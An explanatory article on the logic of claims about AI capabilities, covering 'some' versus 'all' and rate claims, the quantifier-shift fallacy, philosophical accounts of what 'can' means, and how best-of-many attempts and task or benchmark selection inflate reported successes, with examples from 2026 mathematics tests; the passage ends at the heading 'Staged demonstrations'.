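# Existential and universal claims about AI capabilities: how "some" is taken for "all", and how to test the difference

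## What "some" and "all" claims say, and what proves or refutes them

The evidence that would prove or refute a claim about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do depends on the claim's logical form. An existential claim is that at least one case has a property, for example "an AI system solved an open problem in mathematics". A universal claim is that every case in a stated class has the property, for example "AI systems can solve any problem of this kind". Rate claims fall between the two and concern the share of a class that has the property. Most news of AI progress reports something a system did once, which supports an existential claim, but much of the argument that follows is about rates or "all". Quantifiers are words such as "some" and "all" that fix how many cases a statement covers. Quantifier slippage is a move from "some" to "all" or "most" without an argument, or a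 change in the order of "every" and "some".

A test from October 2026 provides examples of each form. First Proof (2026), a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems, gave five systems the same ten problems. Mathematicians had solved all ten but not published the solutions. Under the rules of First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), each system had one attempt at each problem, with no human help, and about thirty expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls several companies' models, solved nine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested directly, solved seven. Humanize, a program built on the model Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, solved none.

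### The two forms and their negations

Let P(x) stand for "ProofCouncil's attempt at problem x produced a correct proof". An attempt is one run of a system on one task, from start to final answer. Logicians write the existential claim as ∃x P(x), "there is an x such that P(x)", and the universal claim as ∀x P(x), "for every x, P(x)". Neither has a definite meaning until someone names the class of cases that x ranges over, which logicians call the domain. Here the class is the ten problems, so both claims can be written out in full:

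∃x P(x) means P(1) or P(2) or … or P(10)

∀x P(x) means P(1) and P(2) and … and P(10)

A statement whose parts are joined by "or" is true if at least one part is true, and a statement whose parts are joined by "and" is false if at least one part is false. So one solved problem proves the existential claim, and one unsolved problem, which logicians call a counterexample, refutes the universal claim.

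Negation turns each form into the other:

¬∃x P(x) is equivalent to ∀x ¬P(x): "it solved none" means that it failed on every problem

¬∀x P(x) is equivalent to ∃x ¬P(x): "it did not solve all" means that it failed on at least one

"None" is a universal claim, so it needs as much evidence as "all" does. "None" and "not all" are easy to confuse in English, because "all the problems were not solved" can mean either. ProofCouncil solved nine problems but not every one, so "not all" is true of it and "none" is false.

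| Claim about the ten problems | Problems solved | ProofCouncil (9) | GPT-6 Astra (7) | Humanize (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some | 1 or more | true | true | false |
| Most | 6 or more | true | true | false |
| All | 10 | false | false | false |
| None | 0 | false | false | true |

Here "some" means "at least one", as it does in logic, so a "some" claim would still be true of a system that solved all ten. In conversation, people often take "some" to mean "some but not all".

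The answers in the table also depend on which property is claimed. The referees scored correctness separately from the treatment of earlier work, and they judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. So "most of its solutions were correct" is true, but "most of its solutions cited the literature adequately" is false. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the project, ProofCouncil produced no solution to one problem because of a technical fault. That failure refutes "it solved every problem it was given", but it is poor evidence about how well the system does mathematics.

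A universal claim is also true when there are no cases it applies to, so "all" implies "some" only when there is at least one case. The October test introduced negative scores for wrong answers, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they had no good solution. If a system left all ten problems blank, "Every answer the system gave was correct" would be true, because there would be no wrong answer to refute it.

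### Closed lists and open classes

If ProofCouncil had also solved the tenth problem, the referees would have proved the universal claim about all ten by checking each one. But most readers want to know about research problems in general, an open class that mathematicians keep adding to and nobody can list in full. For an open class, the list of cases joined by "and" never ends, so some cases remain unchecked however many problems the system solves.

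The philosopher Karl Popper built a theory of science on this point in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). In his example, seeing any number of white swans does not entitle people to conclude that all swans are white. Universal statements, he wrote, are "never derivable from singular statements, but can be contradicted by singular statements". A singular statement describes one particular case. If a system can solve every problem of some kind, it can solve any given problem of that kind, so one problem it can't solve makes the universal claim false. The universal claim can't be deduced from particular successes.

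Popper considered the objection that a defender can always save a claim from refutation by adding an assumption or changing a definition after the fact. For example, someone who claims that a system solves every problem of a certain kind can respond to a failure by saying the problem was not really of that kind. Popper granted that logic alone does not forbid this, but he proposed a methodological rule that scientists should expose their claims to refutation and exclude such escapes. A counterexample therefore fully counts against a claim about AI only if it was clear before the test which cases the claim covered.

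Popper's asymmetry is about proof, and it is hard to dispute. But he also made the much stronger claim that successes cannot make a universal theory even probable. He was arguing against Hans Reichenbach, who thought that induction, the inference from observed cases to general statements, lets science judge how probable general statements are, even though it never reaches certainty. The asymmetry does not settle that dispute, because a person can accept that nine successes out of ten prove nothing about the next problem and still think they are a good reason to expect another success.

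One case proves an existential claim over an open class, but no finite search can refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist". Failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. The same applies to "Some AI system can solve this problem". If all five systems in a test fail, that shows only that those five attempts failed, and another system or another attempt might succeed.

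### Rate claims

Most of the useful claims about capability are rate claims. A person deciding whether to rely on a system already assumes that it succeeds sometimes and fails sometimes, and wants to know how often. For a finite class of n cases, of which k have the property, the rate is

r = k / n

and the claims in the table become statements about k. "Some" means k ≥ 1, "most" means k > n/2, "all" means k = n and "none" means k = 0. ProofCouncil's rate was 0.9 and GPT-6 Astra's was 0.7. The existential claim is equally true of both, so it cannot tell them apart, and the universal claim is equally false of both.

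A single case does not usually settle a rate claim. On a list of ten cases, six successes prove "most" and five failures refute it. If the class is open-ended, testers have to estimate the rate from a sample, and the estimate's reliability depends on the sample's size and how they drew it.

Announcements that AI has solved open problems often omit how many problems it attempted. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) calls such announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) compares that number with the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed to the model, a rate of about 9%. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 results, or about 234, were full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given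 a rate of 45%. The claim that AI solves open problems is true at any of these rates, and a reader who learns only of the solved problems cannot work out the rate.

In an infinite class, however, a rate of 0% is compatible with "some", and a rate of 100% is compatible with "not all". For example, 10 of the first hundred whole numbers are perfect squares, 100 of the first ten thousand, and 1,000 of the first million. The share approaches zero even though there are infinitely many squares. Similarly, a system could in principle have a 100% success rate on an infinite class of tasks and still fail on infinitely many of them.

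### Two errors that share a name

People sometimes use "quantifier shift" for any case where "some" is taken for "all". In logic, the term refers to a more specific mistake, which needs a different check.

Someone who infers "all" from "some" concludes ∀x P(x) from the weaker claim ∃x P(x). For example, they might conclude that GPT-6 Astra can solve any research problem because it solved one. We can test this conclusion by looking at more cases, and in October three of the ten cases were enough to refute it.

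The formal quantifier-shift fallacy reverses the order of two quantifiers. The Fallacy Files' *Quantifier-Shift Fallacy* gives the pattern as a step from "for every x there is a y" to "there is a y for every x", or in symbols from ∀x∃y R(x,y) to ∃y∀x R(x,y). For example, everyone has a mother, but no woman is the mother of everyone. The reverse step is valid. If one person loved everybody, then everybody would be loved by somebody. The entry suggests that people probably make the mistake partly because the invalid step resembles the valid one.

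In its October results, First Proof reports that for each of the ten problems, at least one system gave a correct solution, and that the best system solved nine. These results can be shown in a grid with a row for each problem, a column for each system and a tick for each correct solution. The claim "for every problem there is a system that solved it" is true because every row contains a tick. "There is a system that solved every problem" is false, since it requires a column with ten ticks and the fullest column has nine. "AI solved all ten problems" could mean either, since "AI" can refer to one system or the whole field.

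The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the systems. A row with at least one tick helps a mathematician only if she knows in advance which system to ask, or can recognise the correct proof among five candidates. In the October test, recognising it took a panel of experts. If one column were fully ticked, she would not have to choose between systems. In June 2026, even the weaker claim, that every problem is solved by at least one system, was false. Abouzaid and colleagues found that seven of that round's ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of four systems, and that no system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

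Many capability claims contain more than two quantifiers. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao used the word "some" eight times in a one-sentence template for such claims.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous AI result of 2026 joins a universal theorem to an existential claim about AI. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function that encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, states it in universal form: all the function's non-trivial zeros, meaning the points where its value is zero apart from a well-understood set, lie on one line in the complex plane, the line with real part 1/2. In symbols,

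∀s (if s is a non-trivial zero of ζ, then Re(s) = 1/2)

There are infinitely many such zeros, so no finite list of zeros on the line could have proved the hypothesis, but one zero off the line would have refuted it.

Mathematics has a way around this that is rarely available for claims about a particular AI system's abilities. A mathematician can reason about an arbitrary non-trivial zero, assuming nothing else about it, and whatever follows holds for all of them, so a finite proof can cover infinitely many cases. Such proofs are common in AI mathematics too. Leech and colleagues class most of the results in OpenAI's October release as general proofs and only 78 of the 372 as counterexamples.

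On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after several independent programs had checked it and two tools had confirmed that its theorem exactly matches the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described a formal statement for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* well before the proof existed, so the class and the property were already on record. Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that accepted all 175,187 files, and later confirmed a rewritten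 version of about 76,000 lines.

"An AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis" is an existential claim, so one correct proof that an AI system helped discover is enough to make it true. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the mathematics but did not discuss how Alpöge found it. The main evidence that an AI took part is Alpöge's own account. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) quotes him as saying that he discovered the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model.

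Three months earlier, no case supported the same claim. In August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis. The report was accurate, but it was not evidence that a proof with Claude's help was impossible.

Stronger claims about the event need separate evidence. "Only with AI could anyone have proved it" implies that every proof of the hypothesis involves AI, so a single proof without AI would refute it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that mathematicians are working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI assistance. Even if it holds up, Claude still contributed to the other proof. Williams also raises the possibility that the ability behind the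 November proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

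## What the sentence "AI can do X" leaves unsaid

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao gives a template for a prediction: at some date soon, some AI tools will do some research tasks in some fields of mathematics, at some cost and with some human supervision, some rate of success and some level of quality. Tao means each of the eight "some"s as a free parameter to be given a value, such as "under $100" for the cost. Anyone who reads them all as "at least one" gets an existential claim that one success would prove, at any price and with any amount of help.

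Filling the gaps in different ways produces many claims, which Tao divides roughly into weak and strong. He argues that mathematicians can largely carry on as before if even the weak claims are false, but will find it very hard to keep their present practices if the strongest are true. For the rest of the essay he assumes that AI tools will soon do a "reasonable" fraction of research tasks at a reasonable cost, and says that the exact meaning of "reasonable" is not critical there. This assumption is precise enough for discussing how mathematicians should respond to AI, but too vague to test, because a defender could answer any failure by redefining "reasonable", which is the kind of move that Popper's rule excludes.

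### The seven slots of a capability claim

Claims about AI in other fields have similar gaps. The table lists seven slots for the headline "AI can prove new theorems" and fills each one twice with invented values.

| Slot | A weak claim | A strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| System | an unreleased model inside a custom program | one model that anyone can use |
| Task | one problem in combinatorics | any problem from a list of ten fields |
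| Attempt | one success in 200 attempts | 95% success on the first attempt |
| Budget | $50,000 for the problem | under $100 a problem |
| Human help | a mathematician suggests the strategy and repairs two steps | none after stating the problem |
| Quality standard | correct after revision, with citations missing | publishable as it stands |
| Human compared with | a student who spent a weekend on it | the best specialist in each field |

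Both columns fit the headline. A company with evidence for only the weak claim can print the headline truthfully, but a reader who takes it to mean the strong claim believes something nobody has shown. Even with only two values for each of the seven slots, the headline covers 2⁷ = 128 different claims. Many of these can't be ranked. For example, a cheap system that is right one time in ten is better on budget but worse on success rate than an expensive one that is right nine times in ten.

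Researchers disagree about what counts as the system in a claim that "AI can do X". The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its architecture and trained parameters. They count the prompt, the sampling method and most of the surrounding software as test conditions, though they allow that very complex surrounding software makes a new model. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, argue that for research mathematics the right unit is the whole versioned workflow, including the tools and any people who intervened. The choice determines which system a success or failure is attributed to. On the workflow view, the zero score in October's First Proof test is a result for Humanize, and weaker evidence about Kimi K3, the model inside it.

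The sentence "AI can do X" also leaves unsaid whether a person is helping. Harding and Sharadin distinguish "the model can write malware" from "inexperienced programmers can write malware using the model". The second can be true when the first is false, if the programmers supply what the model lacks. The second claim may matter more for safety, and testing the model alone doesn't settle it.

The budget and attempt slots depend on each other, since at $100 a run, a budget of $10,000 pays for a hundred attempts. Tao puts the computing cost in First Proof's June round at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Adding that figure makes "AI solved seven of ten problems" far more informative. He also reports the quality standard, under which a solution passed if the referees judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

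Even a computer-checked proof fills the quality slot only partly. Jiang and colleagues point out that the check establishes that a particular formal statement follows from the stated axioms, but not that the statement captures the intended problem or that the result is new. They also warn against treating a benchmark score and the solution of an open problem as lower and higher steps on one scale of ability.

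Tao's template has no slot for a human comparison, but many headlines include one. "Better than humans at reviewing contracts" could be true if the humans are average adults, most of whom have never reviewed a contract, and false if they are experienced lawyers or the best lawyer in the field. The people's conditions matter too, since a lawyer with a day and a law library sets a higher standard than one with twenty minutes and no references. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison of two models tests each under the conditions in which it does best, because a prompt that suits one may hold the other back. The same reasoning applies to comparing a model with people.

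### Several systems under one name

A headline can omit that different systems solved different tasks, as they did in October's First Proof test.

| Task | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | solved | failed | failed |
| Find a flaw in a program | failed | solved | failed |
| Forecast a storm's path | failed | failed | solved |

Each task in the table was solved by at least one system, but no system solved all three. Now suppose a journalist adds a fourth column called "AI" and marks a task as solved if any of the three systems solved it. The new column shows all three tasks as solved, and the sentence "AI now does all of these" describes it correctly. A reader who takes that sentence to mean that one system has all three skills has committed the quantifier-shift fallacy.

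The merged column is harmless for some purposes. A company that needs all three jobs done can buy three systems, and its staff can easily tell which one to use for each job. The column misleads when a conclusion depends on one system having all the skills, for example that AI could now run a whole research project without people to pass the work between systems.

Results can also be merged over time or across budgets. A model's spring version may pass one test, and its autumn version may pass another after an update that broke the first skill. If both versions have the same product name, a list of the product's achievements will include both skills, even though no single version had both.

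### What "can" means

Even with all seven slots filled, people disagree about what "can" requires. For example, they may disagree about whether a system can solve a problem if it has a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt. Such cases are common because language models usually generate text partly at random, so they may fail at a request they fulfilled a minute earlier.

The standard account in linguistics makes "can" a claim about possibility. Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, defined the word in terms of compatibility with a body of facts, which varies with the conversation. Schwarz, in *Ability and Possibility*, illustrates the idea with another of Kratzer's examples, "Hydrangeas can grow here". The sentence is true if the growth of hydrangeas is compatible with the local climate and soil. In symbols, with w ranging over possible situations,

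S can do A if and only if ∃w (w is compatible with the relevant facts, and S does A in w)

This is an existential claim about situations, so the system that succeeds once in fifty attempts can solve the problem, and so can one that succeeds once in a trillion. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, with equal chances. With 100,000 possible tokens, its chance of writing a particular 100-token proof is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. That is more than zero, so on the possibility reading UNIFORM can write the proof, along with every other text that fits within its output limit.

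Kenny (1976), in *Human Abilities and Dynamic Modalities*, argued that ability is not this kind of possibility. In the first of two objections that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and can't repeat it. If "can" meant "possibly does", the one hit would prove that the player can hit the bullseye, since whatever happens is possible. Kenny thought one hit doesn't prove an ability, and on his view our system's one success in fifty doesn't either.

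His second objection uses a pack of cards. A person can draw, on request, a card that is either red or black, but can't draw a red one on request, or a black one. Possibility works differently, because if "red or black" is possible, then red is possible or black is possible. This objection is harder to avoid, because the rule it relies on holds even in the weakest standard logics of possibility, while some of those logics drop the rule that whatever happens is possible. Likewise, a model that guesses on true-or-false questions can always give one of the two answers, and one of them is always right, but it doesn't follow that the model can give the right one.

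Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* is one attempt to repair the possibility reading. It adds a presupposition, roughly that some state of the subject is causally sufficient for the action. A system whose internal state gives it only a 2% chance of success seems to fail that condition.

#### A way to succeed by trying

An older idea is that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. It explains the darts player, who would probably miss. But it also implies that a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses was unable to make it, which sounds wrong. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, repair the idea by letting the person try something other than the goal itself:

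S can do A if and only if ∃a (a is practically available to S, and S would do A if S tried a)

A golfer who missed a putt could have made it if another available action, such as aiming slightly to the right, would have worked. Which actions count as available depends on the context. Usually the person has to know that the action is a way to reach the goal, but a bystander with more information may speak of what the person could do if they had all the facts.

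Mandelkern and colleagues apply this to Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard but says she can hit the bullseye on her next throw. She might hit it, but nothing she could try would clearly make that happen, so her claim is not clearly true. They don't call it clearly false either. Our system is in much the same position on its next attempt.

Whether the system can solve the problem also depends on how many attempts the user gets and whether the answers can be checked. In the example of Lizzie, she faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize, and may press only one. She can press the winning button, but in the ordinary sense she can't win the prize, because she doesn't know which button it is. Now suppose our system has a 2% success rate and a user runs it 200 times, with each attempt independent. The chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%,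 and on average four answers will be correct. If the problem calls for a formal proof and a computer can check every candidate, the user is almost guaranteed to find a correct one. If nobody can tell the correct answers from the wrong ones, the user is as badly off as Lizzie. So "the system can solve this problem" may be true for one user and doubtful for another, even though both use the same model with the same success rate.

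An AI system may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense, but Mandelkern and colleagues explain what ability means for machines. On their account, "This elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds" means, roughly, that enough normal people could get it to carry that load. By analogy, "AI can prove this theorem" would mean that enough normal users could get the system to prove it. If only three engineers at the company know the prompt that works, the claim is doubtful, even if those three succeed every time.

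They also distinguish a specific ability ("he can make this shot now") from a general one ("he can make this kind of shot"). The basketball player Stephen Curry may have the general ability to make a very hard shot even if he misses it about half the time. A general ability requires success in a suitable proportion of normal cases, and a low proportion may be enough when success is rare for everyone. People might therefore say that a system with a 2% success rate can solve a problem that has defeated mathematicians for fifty years, but few would say that a system with the same rate can add two numbers.

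The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the account doesn't explain "practically available", a phrase that is itself close in meaning to "able". The entry also describes the philosopher Romy Jaster's view that a person has a general ability if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. On this view, our system lacks the ability unless a very low proportion is sufficient. The sentence "AI can do X" doesn't specify which situations are relevant or what proportion is sufficient.

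The past tense complicates this. *Abilities and Success* (Boylan 2019) describes a terrible darts player who hits the bullseye by luck and says, "I was able to hit the bullseye on that throw." That is hard to deny, since it happened. Similarly, our system was able to solve the problem on the one attempt in fifty that succeeded. People can then easily move from "it was able to" to "it is able to", which is heard as a claim about the next attempt as well. News reports often make the same change, with "solved" in the text and "can solve" in the headline.

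#### Capability in machine learning

Harding and Sharadin adapt the idea of "trying" for machine-learning models. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried, and their test of trying does not depend on the model having intentions. Suppose a model correctly answers 57 when asked for the sum of 23 and 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, and stay the same when "+" is replaced with "plus". A model instructed to answer 57 to every question gets the original sum right by coincidence, and it fails the test because its answer doesn't change when 23 becomes 24.

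To evaluate a model, the tester generates many questions and asks them under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts. The tester then discards the outputs in which the model was not trying to do the task. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions, and lacks it otherwise.

The order of the quantifiers matters here too. Harding and Sharadin require one set of conditions that works across the questions, rather than a different working prompt for each, because testers who may write a new prompt for every question can put the answer into it. The test of trying also guards against such prompts, since a model that repeats an answer from its prompt is not trying to work it out.

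Our system fails this definition if its 2% rate is typical of the whole class of questions, if it tried every time, and if no other conditions raise the rate. But if 40 of the 50 outputs were refusals, the system succeeded in one of ten attempts. If 49 were refusals, it succeeded in its only attempt, though Harding and Sharadin advise caution when so few attempts remain. A better prompt might also bring the rate close to 100%, which would mean the first testers missed a capability the system already had.

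How reliably a model must do X before we say it "can do X" can depend on what X is. For harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may care about a single occurrence. A model that gives a usable recipe for a poison once in fifty requests is dangerous, while one that gives a correct medical diagnosis at the same rate is useless.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, divides tasks by the model's probability of success, p. A task counts as impossible for the model if p is below a tiny bound ε, and as reliably solved if p is above a chosen bound δ. If δ is 0.9, for example, a task with a success rate of 0.02 falls between the two bounds, because the model sometimes solves it but usually fails. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar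 test items, so a result on one item can't establish it. Neither definition specifies what success rate is high enough for a particular job, which depends on how serious an error would be and how easily the user can catch it.

I would be wrong to say the accounts simply disagree about our system, since each answers a slightly different question.

### How context restricts the class

Speakers often leave out the class of cases because their listeners can supply it. Someone who looks around a kitchen and says "every bottle is empty" means the bottles in that kitchen, or perhaps those bought for last night's party, and not the full ones in the shops. The philosophers Jason Stanley and Zoltán Gendler Szabó call this quantifier domain restriction in a paper on the subject, and the class of cases is the domain. *Reply To Bach And Neale* (2000) summarises their view that nouns and noun phrases always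 come with a hidden index for the domain, and that context gives the index its value. The effect extends beyond "every". *Language in Context* (Stanley, 2007) gives the example "Jack is tall", which can convey that Jack is tall for a fourth-grade student, though the sentence doesn't mention school.

Other philosophers think the sentence literally covers every bottle in the universe, and listeners work out the narrower message from what the speaker could sensibly mean. If Stanley and Szabó are right, an engineer who says "the model solves every problem" about last night's test may have said something true. On the other view, the sentence is literally false, but its message may still be true. Either way, the listener has to know which problems the engineer meant.

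Suppose an engineer says "AI can solve mathematics problems" after a system does well on a test of 200 short text questions with numerical answers. Colleagues who saw the test know which problems the engineer means. If a newspaper prints the sentence, readers who don't know about the test may think it covers all school mathematics, or mathematics problems of any kind. The claim has become broader, though nobody has lied and the words are the same. A critic can make the reverse mistake by answering with a failure on a geometry diagram, when the engineer was speaking only of problems in text.

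Context also restricts "can" without anyone saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, who knows how to ride a bicycle but whose bicycle has been stolen. Whether she can ride depends on whether the speakers are taking the theft into account. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case in AI, a model behind a filter that blocks every harmful output. The model can still produce such outputs, but the product that customers use can't. A company spokesperson who says "it can't do that" and a researcher who says "it can" may both be right, if the spokesperson means the product and the researcher means the model.

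### A headline with every slot filled

In July 2024 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a result under the headline "AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems". The Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. AI systems have since scored higher, but the announcement gave enough detail to fill the slots:

In one reported trial in July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts first translated the problems into formal languages, and the systems took up to three days on a problem, whereas the secondary-school students who enter the contest get nine hours for all six. The systems' solutions earned 28 of 42 points under the contest's marking rules, enough for a student to win a silver medal.

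The longer version shows that two systems split the work. Jiang and colleagues note that AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry and AlphaProof the other problems. AlphaProof solved three problems, worth 21 points, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one, worth 7. The cut-off for silver that year was 22, so neither system would have won it alone. Combining them was reasonable, because anyone can tell which problems are geometry, but the "AI" that reached the silver-medal standard was two systems with people preparing their input.

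The word "standard" in the original also suggests that the systems would reach the same level in other years, while the rewritten version covers only six specific problems. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, so the same two systems might have scored lower on a contest with more combinatorics and less algebra.

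## How successes are selected before the public sees them

Google DeepMind's Olympiad announcement covered all six problems, so readers could see that the systems had failed on two of them. Most announcements of AI successes leave out the failures. A company typically runs a system many times on many tasks and publishes some of the results. Journalists and social media users then pass on the most striking ones. Each step can favour successes even when every published result is correct. The results that reach the public are therefore good evidence for existential claims but don't reliably show how often the systems succeed.

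### The best of many attempts

Suppose a system succeeds on each attempt at a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent. It fails on one attempt with probability 1 − p and on all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success, which evaluators call pass@k, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

A system that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A company that runs it 100 times will probably have a success to show, along with about 98 failures. With only 35 attempts, the chance of at least one success is still slightly over 50%.

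| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The attempts can come from many people rather than one company. If a thousand people each try a system once, and it succeeds one time in a thousand, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them sees it succeed. Anyone who does may post the result in good faith, without knowing about the other attempts.

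How much a reader can learn about a system from a reported success depends on k, the number of attempts. Suppose the reader is unsure whether the system's success rate is 2% or 50%. If the company made one attempt and it worked, that outcome is 25 times as likely at 50% as at 2%. If the company made 100 attempts and reported only that at least one worked, the probability of at least one success is 87% at the lower rate and almost 100% at the higher one. That report is only about 1.15 times as likely at the higher rate, so the reader learns almost nothing about which rate is correct.

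The formula also assumes that p is the same on every attempt, but an average can hide large differences between problems. A system that averages 2% might have a 2% chance on every problem, so 100 attempts would probably solve any given one. Or it might always solve two problems in a hundred and never solve the rest. Repeated attempts at the same problem would then make no difference, but trying a hundred different problems would still produce about two successes to announce. Real systems fall somewhere in between. Adamczewski and Bloom found that further attempts, some with larger budgets, raised GPT-6 Astra's total from two to five of the 68 open conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős.

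Researchers sometimes disclose how many attempts they made. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collects case studies from OpenAI and several universities. In one, Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper on gradient descent, a method of minimising a function in small steps, and asked it to improve the main theorem. The theorem held for steps up to 1/L, where L measures how quickly the function's slope can change. The model proved it for steps up to 1.5/L. The paper's second version had already proved it up to 1.75/L, the best possible value. Bubeck states that this was the first experiment of its kind he tried, and that he tried no other paper.

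In another case, the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked the model for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. It wrongly answered that there were none beyond trivial ones. Lupsasca then gave it a simpler version of the equation, without the black hole. After solving that, the model answered the original question correctly. Bubeck and colleagues report both the failed attempt and the successful one, but readers still can't work out a success rate from the collection, because they don't know which case studies would have appeared if the model had done worse.

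### The choice of tasks

A company can also get more successes by choosing easier tasks, or by trying so many that some turn out to be easy. In early 2026, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven began a public database of attempts by language models at open mathematical problems, including failures. Many of the problems come from Thomas Bloom's website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Tao (2026) recommended the database in a social media post that January and estimated the models' true success rate on the Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two".

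With more than 600 problems still open, a success rate of 1% to 2% gives about 6 to 12 solutions. Someone who reads reports of a dozen solutions, and nothing about the other 590 problems, could easily conclude that the models solve such problems routinely. Tao called the total impressive, but noted that the successes were overwhelmingly among the easier problems and that the median Erdős problem was not yet within reach.

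The rate was Tao's own reading. The database's page, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, gives no overall rate, and it warns that "solved" means only that a model produced output claiming a solution. Reviewers can then label the output "accepted" if someone has verified it, "known" if it reproduces an existing result, and "technicality" if it answers the problem's wording but not the intended question. Counting every "solved" entry as a solution would therefore overstate the rate, even though the database includes failures. Most attempts were by GPT-5.2 Pro, so Tao's figure also describes models that companies have since replaced.

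Bloom has explained that the number of Erdős problems solved is a poor measure of progress because the problems differ greatly in difficulty, importance and how much effort mathematicians have spent on them. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the problems that AI solved were obscure until the website made them popular, and were solved with simple changes to well-known techniques. But they count three of the solved problems as famous in their fields, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The pattern that Tao described in January weakened within months.

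By October, the selection of tasks favoured obscure problems less clearly. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release that month included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked as the top open problems in mathematics. That is 18% of the list, about twice the 9% of attempted problems for which OpenAI released any result. The comparison is rough, because the ranking does not measure difficulty and some of the results were partial.

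Task selection can affect research as well as publicity. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, warns that researchers may come to favour questions because automated tools can handle them. If that happened, the share of published problems that AI solves could rise even if the AI did not improve.

### The choice of benchmarks

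A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model. Benchmark results include the failures, so they avoid some of the selection described above, but a company can still choose which benchmarks to publish. Suppose two equally good models each have an even chance of scoring higher on any one of 20 independent benchmarks. The first model's developer can expect to win about ten and has a more than 99% chance of winning at least five, which is enough to publish a chart of five benchmarks with its model ahead on all of them.

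A company can also test many versions of a model and publish the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with some random error, the best score will on average be too high by about twice the typical size of that error. LMArena, the organisation behind the ranking, replied that any developer could submit more models, and that it was not unfair for one to run more tests than another. That answers the complaint about unequal treatment, but the best of 27 such scores would still be too high on average even if every developer had the same opportunity.

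Epoch AI, the research group that produced FrontierMath Erdős with Bloom, also runs a benchmark of other unsolved problems. The benchmark's overview, *About FrontierMath*, acknowledges that announced results such as the one on unit distances "function as an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Epoch AI built the benchmark to help answer the questions these results leave open, and used mathematicians' opinions to sort the problems into levels of significance.

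### Staged demonstrations

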